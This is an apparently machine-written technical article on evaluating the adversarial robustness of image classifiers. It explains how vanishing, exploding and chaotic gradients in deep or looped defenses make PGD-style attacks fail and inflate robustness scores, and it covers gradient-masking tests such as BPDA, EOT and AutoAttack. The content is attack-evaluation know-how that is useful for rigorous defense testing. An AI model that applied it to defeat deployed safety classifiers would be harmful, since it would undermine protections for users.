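# Why white-box gradient attacks become unreliable on very deep or recurrent computations, and how gradient masking is detected

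## White-box attacks and the meaning of gradient masking

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a machine learning model makes a mistake on it. In the textbook case, the attacker takes a photograph that an image classifier labels correctly and changes its pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that the classifier assigns a different label. Researchers have proposed many defenses that change the model, its training, or the image before it reaches the model, but most have not lasted. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) blame much of this on inadequate testing, because later work showed that most of the published evaluations were incorrect or incomplete.

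Researchers usually test a defense by attacking it. In a white-box attack, the tester has full knowledge of the model and uses its gradients to find the small input changes that do the most damage. This works only if the gradients are informative. When a model or defense runs hundreds of steps in sequence, or repeats the same step many times, the gradients can be close to zero, extremely large, misleading or wrong. The attack then fails even though harmful inputs exist, and the robustness score is too high.

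### Threat models and budgets

A claim of robustness means little unless its author specifies the attacker. Researchers call this specification the threat model. Carlini and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still uses this division. The attacker's goal may be to produce any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack).

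The attacker's capabilities are usually defined by a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the maximum distance between the altered input and the original. For images, the most common distance is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single number in the input. Image files store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these values to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, which papers also round to 0.031 or write as 8, therefore lets the attacker change every color value of every pixel at once, raising or lowering each independently by up to 8 of the 255 steps. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 such values.

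Nobody expects real attackers to respect such a limit. Carlini and colleagues call the threat model "highly limited", but defend it by arguing that a system that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, its weights and every detail of the defense. If the defense uses randomness, the attacker knows the distribution but not the values that the system will draw at test time. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when everything about its design is public. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) also argues that it makes no sense to cap the attacker's computing time artificially, because a model is not more robust if an adversarial example takes ten seconds to find instead of one. This point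 is important for long computations.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference point for the field. It repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

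Here $x$ is the original input, $x^t$ is the altered version after $t$ steps, $y$ is the correct label, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, which stay fixed. The loss $L$ grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. Its gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each input value. The function $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each entry, and $\alpha$ is the step size. $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves any result outside $x+S$ to the nearest point in it. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the projection just clips each value to within $\epsilon$ of its original value.

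Close to $x^t$ the loss is roughly linear, so a change $\delta$ raises it by about $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $g$ is the gradient. If each $\delta_i$ can be anywhere between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, this sum is largest when every $\delta_i$ equals $\alpha$ times the sign of $g_i$, which is why the attack uses only the sign. A tiny gradient therefore works as well as a large one if its signs are right, but once the computer rounds an entry to exactly zero, the attack no longer moves that pixel.

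The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a predecessor of PGD that needs less computation, takes a single step of size $\epsilon$. With a budget of 8, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from a random starting point in steps of size 2, taking 7 steps during training and 20 in their hardest test. They also restarted the attack 100,000 times on individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD. The conjecture rests on experiments with ordinary convolutional networks of moderate depth, where the gradient is informative.

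### How the gradient reaches the input

Software computes $\nabla_x L$ by backpropagation. While the model runs, the program records every operation and its inputs; this record is the computation graph. Write the model as a chain of $n$ steps, $h_0 = x$ and $h_k = f_k(h_{k-1})$, with the loss $\ell(h_n)$ at the end. Each step has a Jacobian $J_k$, the matrix of derivatives of the step's outputs with respect to its inputs. By the chain rule,

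$$\nabla_x L = J_1^{\top} J_2^{\top} \cdots J_n^{\top}\, \nabla \ell(h_n).$$

The backward pass computes this product from right to left. It multiplies the gradient at the output by $J_n^\top$, then multiplies the result by $J_{n-1}^\top$, and so on back to the input. It needs the intermediate states $h_k$ because each Jacobian depends on the state its step was applied to.

Unrolling a loop, which means writing out each of its steps, turns it into the same kind of chain. If a program applies a function $g$ three times, starting from $x$, the result is $g(g(g(x)))$, and the gradient passes through the Jacobian of $g$ at $h_2$, then $h_1$, then $h_0$. The formula for $g$ is the same at every step, but the Jacobians generally differ because the states do. Unrolled chains get long quickly. If a defense cleans an image in 100 rounds and each round runs a 20-layer network, the gradient passes through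 2,000 layers, plus the classifier's own, to reach the pixels. A recurrent network applies one set of weights to each element of a sequence, so its unrolled chain is as long as the sequence.

The gradient is a product, so a fault in one factor affects everything the backward pass computes after it. For example, rounding to the nearest whole number has derivative zero almost everywhere. If all the information in a 2,000-layer network must pass through one rounding step, the gradient at the input is zero, however well behaved the other 1,999 layers are.

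### What a failed attack proves

An attacker can show that a model is vulnerable with one adversarial example within the budget, but a defender would have to rule out every allowed perturbation of every input to show that it is robust. Athalye and colleagues call this an asymmetry between attacking defenses and building them. Robustness can in principle be calculated exactly, but Carlini and colleagues note that this is usually intractable. Random trials are no substitute, because a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in a billion cases. Testers therefore use gradients to search for adversarial examples, and their results depend heavily on the quality of those gradients.

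The number that papers report is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a given attack. It is an upper bound on the share that no allowed attack could break. Let $s_A(i)$ be 1 if the model still classifies input $i$ correctly after attack $A$, and 0 if not, and let $R^*$ be the true worst-case accuracy over $N$ inputs. Every success of an attack exhibits a real adversarial example, while a failure may only mean that the search went badly, so

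$$R^* \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \min_A s_A(i) \;\le\; \min_A \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} s_A(i).$$

The middle term counts an input as broken if any of several attacks breaks it. It is therefore at least as tight as the score of the best single attack, and tighter whenever different attacks succeed on different inputs.

Mądry and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 show that the bound falls as the attack improves. They trained a network on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training, and measured 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images. At a budget of 8, the same network's robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

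Sometimes a proof limits how far the true value can fall below the bound. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a classifier of handwritten digits trained in a way that makes it possible to prove that some inputs have no adversarial example. The proof covers 93.32% of the inputs, and the attacks left 93.96% unbroken. The true value lies between the two, a range narrow enough for practical purposes. Most models have no such proof, so a high percentage of unbroken inputs could mean either that the model is strong or that the attack's search failed.

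### Gradient masking

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term gradient masking for defenses that build a model without useful gradients. Its example is a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives an input the label of the most similar training example. The classifier's output is flat almost everywhere and jumps where the label changes, so an attack has no slope to follow. Such models often remain vulnerable to adversarial examples made for a smoother version of the same model.

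They showed this by training a substitute, a second model that imitates the target's answers to queries and has gradients of its own. One target had been adversarially trained at a budget of 0.15. Attacks at 0.3 through its own gradients succeeded on 10.12% of inputs, while examples made on the substitute and transferred to the target succeeded on 38.54%. The target's own gradients therefore led to only a fraction of the inputs that could fool it. The substitute did not always do better. After training at a budget of 0.3, both attacks mostly failed at 0.3, and at 0.4 the target's own gradients worked better than the substitute's.

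Later papers broadened the term. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), which critiques a score meant to give a lower bound on the perturbation needed to fool a model, applies the term to gradients that are too small, too noisy or wrongly directed, whether or not the defender intended this. Masking can arise even with no defense in place. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in two ordinary image networks trained on voting data, and attributes them to the limits of floating-point arithmetic, since the networks had become so confident in their outputs that the derivatives rounded to zero.

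### Obfuscated gradients and the 2018 survey

Athalye and colleagues gave the name obfuscated gradients to masking that follows from the way a defense is built, and they separated three kinds.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because the defense contains a non-differentiable operation or is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding is one example. It replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and small changes to the input usually leave the row unchanged. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding in the forward pass but differentiated a smooth approximation in the backward pass, a technique they named BPDA. This reduced robust accuracy to 30%, below the 47% they list for adversarial training without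 the encoding.

Stochastic gradients come from randomized defenses. Each run uses new random draws and gives a different gradient, and a step that suits one draw may be useless on the next. The remedy is expectation over transformation, or EOT, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, had developed for another purpose: adversarial objects that go on fooling a classifier when the angle or viewpoint changes. The attacker maximizes the average loss over the distribution $T$ of random transformations $t$. Because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, it is enough to sample:

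$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, L(t(x)) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(t_j(x)).$$

One defense in the survey randomly resized each image and then randomly padded it. Its designers' strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and they dismissed attacking over more of the random choices as computationally impossible. An attack using EOT reduced accuracy to 0%.

Deep computations produce the kind of gradient masking called vanishing or exploding gradients. Athalye and colleagues found it in defenses that evaluate a neural network many times over, which amounts to one extremely deep network. Their two cases, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, run a loop that moves the input toward more typical images before classification. The attacks avoided differentiating through the loop by using either BPDA or reparameterization, which searches over a different set of variables so that the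 loop is no longer part of the calculation.

The survey covered the nine defenses at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, in part. Of the other two, one was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and the other claimed only 16% accuracy under perturbations of up to 0.015, where adversarial training keeps over 70%. Nine papers from one conference are a small sample, though all nine had passed peer review when testing against iterative attacks was already standard.

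### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein responded to this record with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the tester to tune. An input counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead tries random changes, keeping those that help. For randomized defenses, the PGD versions average 20 gradients at each step, following EOT.

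The two PGD versions differ in their loss. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, whose gradient shrinks to zero when a model is very confident in the correct class. The other uses a ratio of differences between the model's raw class scores, which stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by a constant. On one CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy, accuracy was 79.67% under the cross-entropy version and 41.16% under the ratio version. Croce and Hein measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 deterministic models, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They propose the battery as a minimal test for new defenses, which is a fair description because it isn't adapted to the particular defense being tested.

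Three of the battery's four attacks depend on the same backward pass through the model, so on very long computations, whatever ruins the gradient for one can ruin it for all three. The fourth, Square Attack, does not use gradients, and on one model where FAB found no adversarial examples, it caused most of the drop in accuracy. But Square Attack is often the weakest of the four when gradients are sound. On a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 53.10% under Square Attack and 44.04% under the whole battery, so a tester relying on Square Attack alone would have overestimated the model's robustness by about nine points.

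## How depth shrinks or inflates the gradient

The input gradient of an $n$-step chain contains a product of $n$ Jacobians, so it shrinks exponentially with $n$ if most of these matrices shrink the vectors they multiply, and grows exponentially if most stretch them. Researchers worked this out in the 1990s for the training of recurrent networks, which depends on the same kind of product. This affects attacks somewhat differently, because PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, not its size.

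### Bounding the product

The singular values of a matrix measure how much it can stretch or shrink a vector. Suppose each step has as many outputs as inputs, and write $s_{\max}(J_k)$ and $s_{\min}(J_k)$ for the largest and smallest singular values of step $k$'s Jacobian. Multiplying a vector by $J_k^\top$ changes its length by a factor between these two numbers, so over the whole chain

$$\prod_{k=1}^{n} s_{\min}(J_k)\,\|\nabla \ell(h_n)\| \;\le\; \|\nabla_x L\| \;\le\; \prod_{k=1}^{n} s_{\max}(J_k)\,\|\nabla \ell(h_n)\|.$$

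If every $s_{\max}$ is at most 0.9, the gradient must vanish as the chain gets longer. Large values of $s_{\max}$ do not guarantee that it grows, because the gradient may not point in the direction that the matrix stretches.

*On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2013) applies this bound to a network with the update $h_k = W\phi(h_{k-1}) + W_{\text{in}}u_k + b$, where $u_k$ is the input at step $k$, $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each entry separately, and $W$, $W_{\text{in}}$ and $b$ are weights. The Jacobian of a step is $W$ times a diagonal matrix of the slopes of $\phi$. If no slope exceeds $\gamma$ and the largest singular value of $W$ is $\lambda_1$, a step can stretch the gradient by at most $\gamma\lambda_1$. The gradient therefore vanishes whenever $\lambda_1 < 1/\gamma$. For tanh, $\gamma$ is 1. For the sigmoid,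 $\gamma$ is 1/4, so the gradient vanishes whenever $\lambda_1 < 4$. The gradient can explode only if $\lambda_1 > 1/\gamma$, but this condition does not guarantee that it will.

Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) stated the condition in terms of eigenvalues in an earlier version of the paper, but small eigenvalues don't guarantee that a product of different matrices shrinks vectors. The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, yet it stretches some vectors more than tenfold. Applying this matrix repeatedly eventually shrinks every vector, but applying other matrices in between can prevent that.

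The choice of $\phi$ also affects whether the gradient is more likely to vanish or explode. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) describes vanishing as the more pressing problem with sigmoids, and explosion as easier to imagine with rectified linear units, which output $\max(0, x)$ and have slope 1 for every positive input.

Vanishing gradients can hinder many attacks more than they hinder training. The gradient for a recurrent network's shared weights is a sum of contributions from all the steps, and the recent contributions pass through only a few Jacobians, so the network can still learn from them when the distant ones have vanished. But when a defense takes in an image once and then processes it for 1,000 steps, the attacker's whole gradient passes through all 1,000 Jacobians.

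### When a vanishing gradient is correct

A derivative near zero is not always a numerical error. *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* (Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, 1994) studies systems that must store a bit of information despite noisy inputs. They can do this by staying near an attractor, a state toward which nearby states move when the same function acts on them repeatedly. Each step brings nearby states closer together, so the effect of noise dies out. The paper proves that this contraction also makes the derivative of the later state with respect to the earlier one go to zero.

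A single neuron shows how this affects an attack. Let $x_k = \tanh(2x_{k-1})$. The neuron settles at about 0.96 if it starts at 0.1, and at about −0.96 if it starts at −0.1, so changing the input by 0.2 flips the sign of the output. But the derivative of $x_{100}$ with respect to the starting value, measured at 0.1, is about $10^{-74}$. This is correct, since a tiny change to the starting value makes almost no difference after 100 steps, but it doesn't reflect the effect of the larger change that would flip the sign. At a starting value of exactly 0, on the boundary between the two outcomes, the derivative is $2^{100}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. Pascanu and colleagues identify crossing such boundaries as a sufficient cause of exploding gradients.

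In one experiment, Bengio and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust only the inputs, much as an attack does. They tuned the first few inputs to a tanh neuron with a recurrent weight of 1.25 so that it would end near 0.8 or −0.8, while noise entered at the later steps. For long sequences, the search rarely succeeded. They also trained the weights of small recurrent networks with simulated annealing, a random search that uses no gradients. It did well on all three test problems but took about ten times as long as the other methods. Those networks had at most 25 adjustable weights, so the result is weak evidence about searching over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

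### Where the arithmetic fails

Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, which limits how small or large it can be. The standard 32-bit format keeps full precision down to about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$. Smaller numbers lose digits, and the smallest positive number it can store is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$. If the gradient has size 1 at the output and every step multiplies it by 0.9, it is about $2.7 \times 10^{-5}$ after 100 steps, which the format still stores at full precision. After 1,000 steps it is about $1.7 \times 10^{-46}$, which rounds to zero. If every step multiplies it by 1.1 instead, it reaches about $2.5 \times 10^{41}$ after 1,000 steps. This exceeds the largest finite 32-bit number, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, so the computer records infinity. Later operations such as infinity minus infinity have no defined result, so the gradient entries they produce have no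 usable sign.

Many programs use 16-bit numbers to save time and memory, but the standard 16-bit format fails much sooner because it keeps full precision only down to about $6 \times 10^{-5}$ and cannot store anything above 65,504. The table gives the number of steps after which each format fails, again starting from a gradient of size 1.

| Format | Loses digits (0.9 per step) | Rounds to zero (0.9 per step) | Overflows (1.1 per step) |
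|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 93 | 165 | 117 |
| 32-bit | 829 | 987 | 931 |
| 64-bit | 6,724 | 7,073 | 7,448 |

The number of steps a gradient takes to reach zero depends heavily on the factor by which each step multiplies it. At 0.99 per step, a 32-bit gradient stays nonzero for more than 10,000 steps. In a sigmoid network with $\lambda_1 = 1$, each step shrinks the gradient to a quarter of its size or less, so it reaches zero within 75 steps.

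The counts also assume that the computer rounds only once, at the end. A real backward pass rounds after every step, which can stop a tiny gradient from ever reaching zero. For example, if a gradient is four times the smallest positive 32-bit number, multiplying it by 0.9 gives 3.6 times that number, which rounds back up to four, so repeating the multiplication never shrinks it. In a network, where each gradient entry is a sum of many such products, the one or two digits that remain at this scale are not reliable.

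A gradient can lose precision well before its values become too large or too small for the number format. Suppose the chain multiplies the gradient by 0.9 per step along one direction and by 0.8 along another. After about 140 steps, the second component is so small relative to the first that adding it in 32-bit arithmetic changes nothing. At a pixel where the larger contributions cancel, rounding error then determines the gradient's sign. The format may also be less precise than the tester thinks. According to *Busting the Paper Ballot*, PyTorch by default runs convolutions on supported NVIDIA hardware in a shortened format that has the range of 32-bit numbers but only 10 bits for the digits instead of 23.

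If the only problem is that the whole gradient is too small, the tester can multiply the loss by a large constant before the backward pass. Every gradient value then grows by the same constant, because the backward pass is linear in the gradient it starts from. If each step shrinks the gradient by a factor of 0.9, doubling the constant offsets the shrinkage from fewer than seven steps, so rescaling the gradient repeatedly during the backward pass works better for very long chains. Neither method recovers digits that rounding has already removed.

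### Which attacks suffer first

Since $\mathrm{sgn}(c\,g) = \mathrm{sgn}(g)$ for any positive constant $c$, shrinking the gradient does not harm PGD under an $\ell_\infty$ budget until entries round to zero or lose so many digits that their signs become unreliable. Inflating the gradient does not harm PGD either until the numbers overflow.

Under an $\ell_2$ budget, which limits straight-line distance, PGD usually divides the gradient by its length before each update. In exact arithmetic, this also removes the scale. But a program that squares the entries to compute the length can fail while the entries are still nonzero, because the square of any number with magnitude below about $2.6 \times 10^{-23}$ rounds to zero in 32 bits. If an entry shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step of the computation, its square rounds to zero after 494 steps, about half the number it takes for the entry itself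 to do so.

Attacks that include a distance penalty in their objective are more fragile. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 attack, which Athalye and colleagues used for $\ell_2$ distances, looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that minimizes

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta).$$

The function $f$ falls as the classifier gets closer to a mistake, and $c$ sets the weight of $f$ relative to the distance. The gradient of the whole objective is $2\delta + c\,g$, where $g$ is the gradient of $f$. If $g$ stays roughly constant, the search stops at $\delta = -c\,g/2$, where the two terms cancel. Suppose an entry of $g$ has shrunk to $0.9^{100}$ and $c = 1$. The attack then changes that color value by about 0.000013, or roughly 1/300 of one of the 255 color steps. To change it by 8/255, the attacker needs $c \approx 2{,}400$, or $c \approx 5 \times 10^{21}$ after 500 steps of shrinkage instead of 100. PGD would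 work at either depth, but this attack can compensate only if the tester lets the search over $c$ cover such a range.

Adam, a common optimizer for attacks with a distance penalty, can stall for a related reason. It divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square, so the size of each update is nearly independent of the gradient's scale. To avoid dividing by zero, Adam adds a small constant to the denominator, usually $10^{-8}$. Once the gradient is much smaller than this constant, the updates shrink with it. If the gradient shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at each step of the computation, it falls below the constant after 175 steps. After 300 steps, Adam's updates are about two millionths of their normal size. The tester then sees a loss that barely changes and may conclude that the attack has converged.

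### Saturation of the loss

The gradient can also vanish at the output, before it has passed through a single layer. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each class $i$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities $p_i$. Croce and Hein write the gradient of the cross-entropy loss as

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

When a model is very confident, $p_y - 1$ and the other probabilities are all tiny, so the gradient is tiny too, even if the logits respond strongly to the input. In 32-bit arithmetic with two classes, $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 once the correct logit leads by about 17.3, but the other probability does not round to zero until the lead reaches about 104. Between these two leads, the gradient is nonzero but lacks the correct logit's term.

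The voting experiments in *Busting the Paper Ballot* show that shallow networks can also saturate. A network with only three convolutional layers, trained on clearly filled and clearly empty ballot bubbles, gave a gradient of exactly zero at the first PGD step for all 500 filled bubbles tested. Its average probabilities on those images were 1 and 0 to the precision reported. None of the 500 empty bubbles gave a zero gradient, and the average probability of the wrong class on them was about $1.4 \times 10^{-21}$, which is still within floating-point range. A 20-layer network gave zero gradients for all 1,000 images.

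Defensive distillation, a 2016 defense, produced this kind of saturation as a side effect. It trains a network with a softmax that first divides the logits by a constant, the temperature, and it removes the division at test time. With a temperature of 20, if the correct class's logit leads by 10 after the division in training, it leads by 200 at test time. The wrong class then has a probability of about $10^{-87}$, which rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point. Carlini and Wagner broke the defense in 2017 with attacks that compute their loss from the logits, bypassing the softmax.

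Their loss is $\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$, whose coefficients are 1 and −1 however confident the model is. Croce and Hein compared it with cross-entropy on 43 models trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Their best fixed-step version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the logit difference. They also ran PGD with cross-entropy on a model where nearly every gradient entry was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change any prediction, restored the gradients and made the attack much stronger.

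Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, choose the constant separately for each input, based on the gap between its two largest logits. This keeps the coefficients in the cross-entropy gradient from becoming tiny, and they report stronger attacks than with cross-entropy or the plain logit difference. Their analysis also shows why none of these losses helps with depth. For an input that the model still classifies correctly, the main term in the gradient is a coefficient times $\nabla_x(z_{\text{second}} - z_{\text{top}})$, the gradient of the difference between the two largest logits. Scaling the logits changes only the coefficient. In a long chain, the gradient of the logit difference is the product of all the Jacobians. If each step multiplies it by 0.9, a logit-based loss starts the backward pass with a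 gradient of normal size and still ends with zero after 1,000 steps.

### Why ordinary deep networks are easy to attack

Image classifiers with a hundred or more layers are usually easy to attack with PGD, although a chain of that length at 0.5 per layer would shrink the gradient by a factor of $10^{30}$. Most of them use residual connections, which add each block's input to its output, so $h_k = h_{k-1} + F_k(h_{k-1})$. If $A_k$ is the Jacobian of $F_k$, the Jacobian of the whole block is $I + A_k$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying out the product gives

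$$\prod_k (I + A_k) = I + \sum_k A_k + \text{products of two or more } A_k.$$

The first term passes the output gradient back to the input without shrinking it. If each $A_k$ changes a vector by at most 1% of its length, 100 blocks multiply the gradient's length by between 0.37 and 2.7.

If each $A_k$ can change a vector by up to 10% of its length, the worst-case limits over 100 blocks are much wider, from $2.7 \times 10^{-5}$ to about 14,000. Reaching either limit requires every block to shrink the vector, or every block to stretch it, by the full 10%. If the blocks act like independent random matrices, the typical growth is only about $1.01^{50} \approx 1.6$. Normalization layers, which rescale activations to a standard spread, help keep the $A_k$ small.

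The idea is older than residual image networks. El Hihi and Bengio, in *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*, blamed the vanishing gradient on "too many products" and added slower-changing units so that the gradient could travel through fewer steps. On sequences of up to 100 elements, networks with more time scales generally learned long-range dependencies better. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) uses units connected to themselves with a weight of 1. Pascanu and colleagues note that this design addresses vanishing gradients but not exploding ones. Mikolov, Joulin and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Longer Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, kept part of the recurrent weight matrix close to the identity. Their much simpler network matched the LSTM's performance on language modeling.

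Training probably affects how useful the gradients are as much as architecture does. Training a deep classifier requires useful gradients from the loss back to the earliest layers, and an attack follows almost the same path back to the pixels. There is no similar reason to expect useful gradients from a defense that runs a loop only at test time, because nobody needed to differentiate through the loop to build the defense.

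Such a loop can still shrink or inflate the gradient when its steps have residual form. Suppose a defense cleans an image by taking small steps of size $\eta$ down the gradient of some function $E$, so that $h_k = h_{k-1} - \eta\nabla E(h_{k-1})$. Each Jacobian is $I - \eta H$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $E$. If $H$ changes little from step to step, nearly the same matrix acts every time and its effects accumulate, whereas in a stack of separately trained blocks the $A_k$ differ and their effects can partly cancel. Each step then multiplies the gradient by 0.9 in directions where $\eta H$ has eigenvalue 0.1, and by 1.1 where the eigenvalue is −0.1, so a single loop can make the gradient vanish in some directions and explode in others.

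## How repeated computation makes gradient directions misleading

Software can compute an input gradient exactly, with no entry too large or too small to store, and an attack that follows it can still fail. The gradient is the slope of the loss at a single point, and that slope may reverse long before the end of a PGD step, which is often 2/255. A change $\delta$ to the input changes the loss by

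$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) = g^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \dots$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. PGD chooses $\delta$ from the first term alone, so it can only be relied on while that term outweighs the rest. In a long repeated computation, the later terms can outweigh it at any step size an attacker would normally use.

### A worked example: the logistic map

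A single number is enough to show the problem. The logistic map replaces a number $z$ between 0 and 1 with $4z(1-z)$. Let $F_n(z)$ be the result of applying it $n$ times. If $z = \sin^2\varphi$, each application doubles the angle, because $4\sin^2\varphi\cos^2\varphi = \sin^2 2\varphi$. Therefore

$$F_n(z) = \sin^2(2^n\varphi), \qquad F_n'(z) = \frac{2^n \sin(2^{n+1}\varphi)}{\sin 2\varphi}.$$

On average, the derivative doubles in size with each application, and $F_n$ has $2^{n-1}$ peaks, all of height 1. At $n = 8$ there are 128 peaks between 0 and 1. Their average spacing is 0.0078, almost exactly the size of a PGD step of 2/255.

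Suppose an attacker starts at $z = 0.3$ with a budget of 8/255 and wants an output above 0.9. The output at 0.3 is 0.448. By the chain rule, the slope is the product of $4(1-2z)$ over the eight states the map passes through. Rounded to two decimals, these factors are 1.60, −2.72, −0.30, −3.95, 3.82, 3.30, 1.43 and −2.97, and their unrounded product is about 278. A step of 2/255 should therefore raise the output by 2.18, to 2.63, although no output can exceed 1. The actual output after the step is 0.050. The slope there is −121, so PGD steps back to 0.3 and then alternates between the two points, never reaching an output above the initial 0.448.

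The allowed interval contains six peaks, and about 22% of its points give an output above 0.9. Ten random draws find at least one such point about 92% of the time. Over the whole range from 0 to 1, the share is about 20%, and ten draws succeed about 90% of the time. Gradient steps of 2/255 do worse than random draws in this interval. Every full step overshoots the peak it was climbing and stops short of the next, so none can end at an output above 0.72. Restarting PGD from random points helps mainly because each starting point is a random draw.

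Smaller steps would fix the attack at $n = 8$. The nearest peak is at about 0.303, and PGD with steps of 0.25/255 brings the output above 0.9 on its second step. But each further application of the map halves the distance between peaks. At $n = 10$, the peaks near 0.3 are closer together than 1/255, so the output rises and falls between neighboring color values that an image file can store. After roughly 25 applications in 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error in the starting value has grown to the size of the whole range, so even the forward result is unreliable.

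Random search works less well on images than in this example, because an image has thousands of values instead of one, and adversarial examples usually fill far less than a fifth of the allowed region.

### Chaos in unrolled loops

The logistic map is chaotic, which means its states stay bounded while the distance between nearby states grows exponentially. The Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ is the long-run average growth rate of that distance, measured as a natural logarithm per step. For the logistic map it is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. *Position* (2026), a paper on time-series models, points out that the same product of Jacobians defines both the largest Lyapunov exponent and the loss gradient. If that exponent is positive, the product diverges as the chain gets longer.

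*Greedy dynamical meta-learning* (2026) gives $1/\lambda$ as a rough limit on how far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted. For an attack, the step size matters too. If the states have a range of about 1, a step of size $\alpha$ grows to fill that range after about

$$n^* = \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\lambda}$$

iterations. Beyond $n^*$, the change that the gradient predicts is larger than any change that can occur. For a step of 2/255, $n^*$ is 7 for the logistic map and 97 for a loop with an exponent of only 0.05, so a defense with mild instability can become hard to attack through its exact gradient after about 100 iterations.

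Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, describe such gradients as formally "correct" but possibly of no use to an algorithm. By their criterion, a loop is stable if all the eigenvalues of one step's Jacobian have magnitude below 1. If some exceed 1 in magnitude, the product of Jacobians can grow exponentially and the loop may be chaotic. The criterion is only a guide because, as *Dynamical Isometry is Achieved in Residual Networks in a Universal Way* (2018) notes, the singular values of a network's Jacobian cannot easily be read from its eigenvalues. Measuring growth over the whole product is safer, and Metz and colleagues did this as well.

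One of their experiments used Ant, a simulated walking robot controlled by a neural network, in the physics simulator Brax. With ordinary initial weights, many eigenvalues of a single simulation step exceeded 1, and the gradient grew exponentially with the number of steps. Multiplying the initial weights by 0.01 kept the eigenvalues near 1 and stopped the growth. The loss along a random line through the weights was smooth when the simulation ran for a few steps and sharply curved when it ran for many.

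Training with gradients through 400 steps produced no useful way of walking, despite an extensive search over settings. Stopping the backward pass at regular intervals worked, but only for a narrow range of interval lengths. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of a gradient, never produced positive performance. PGD's sign operation also discards a gradient's size, which does not help if the direction is useless. The gradients in this experiment were for the robot's control weights rather than an input image, but the derivative passes through the same kind of product.

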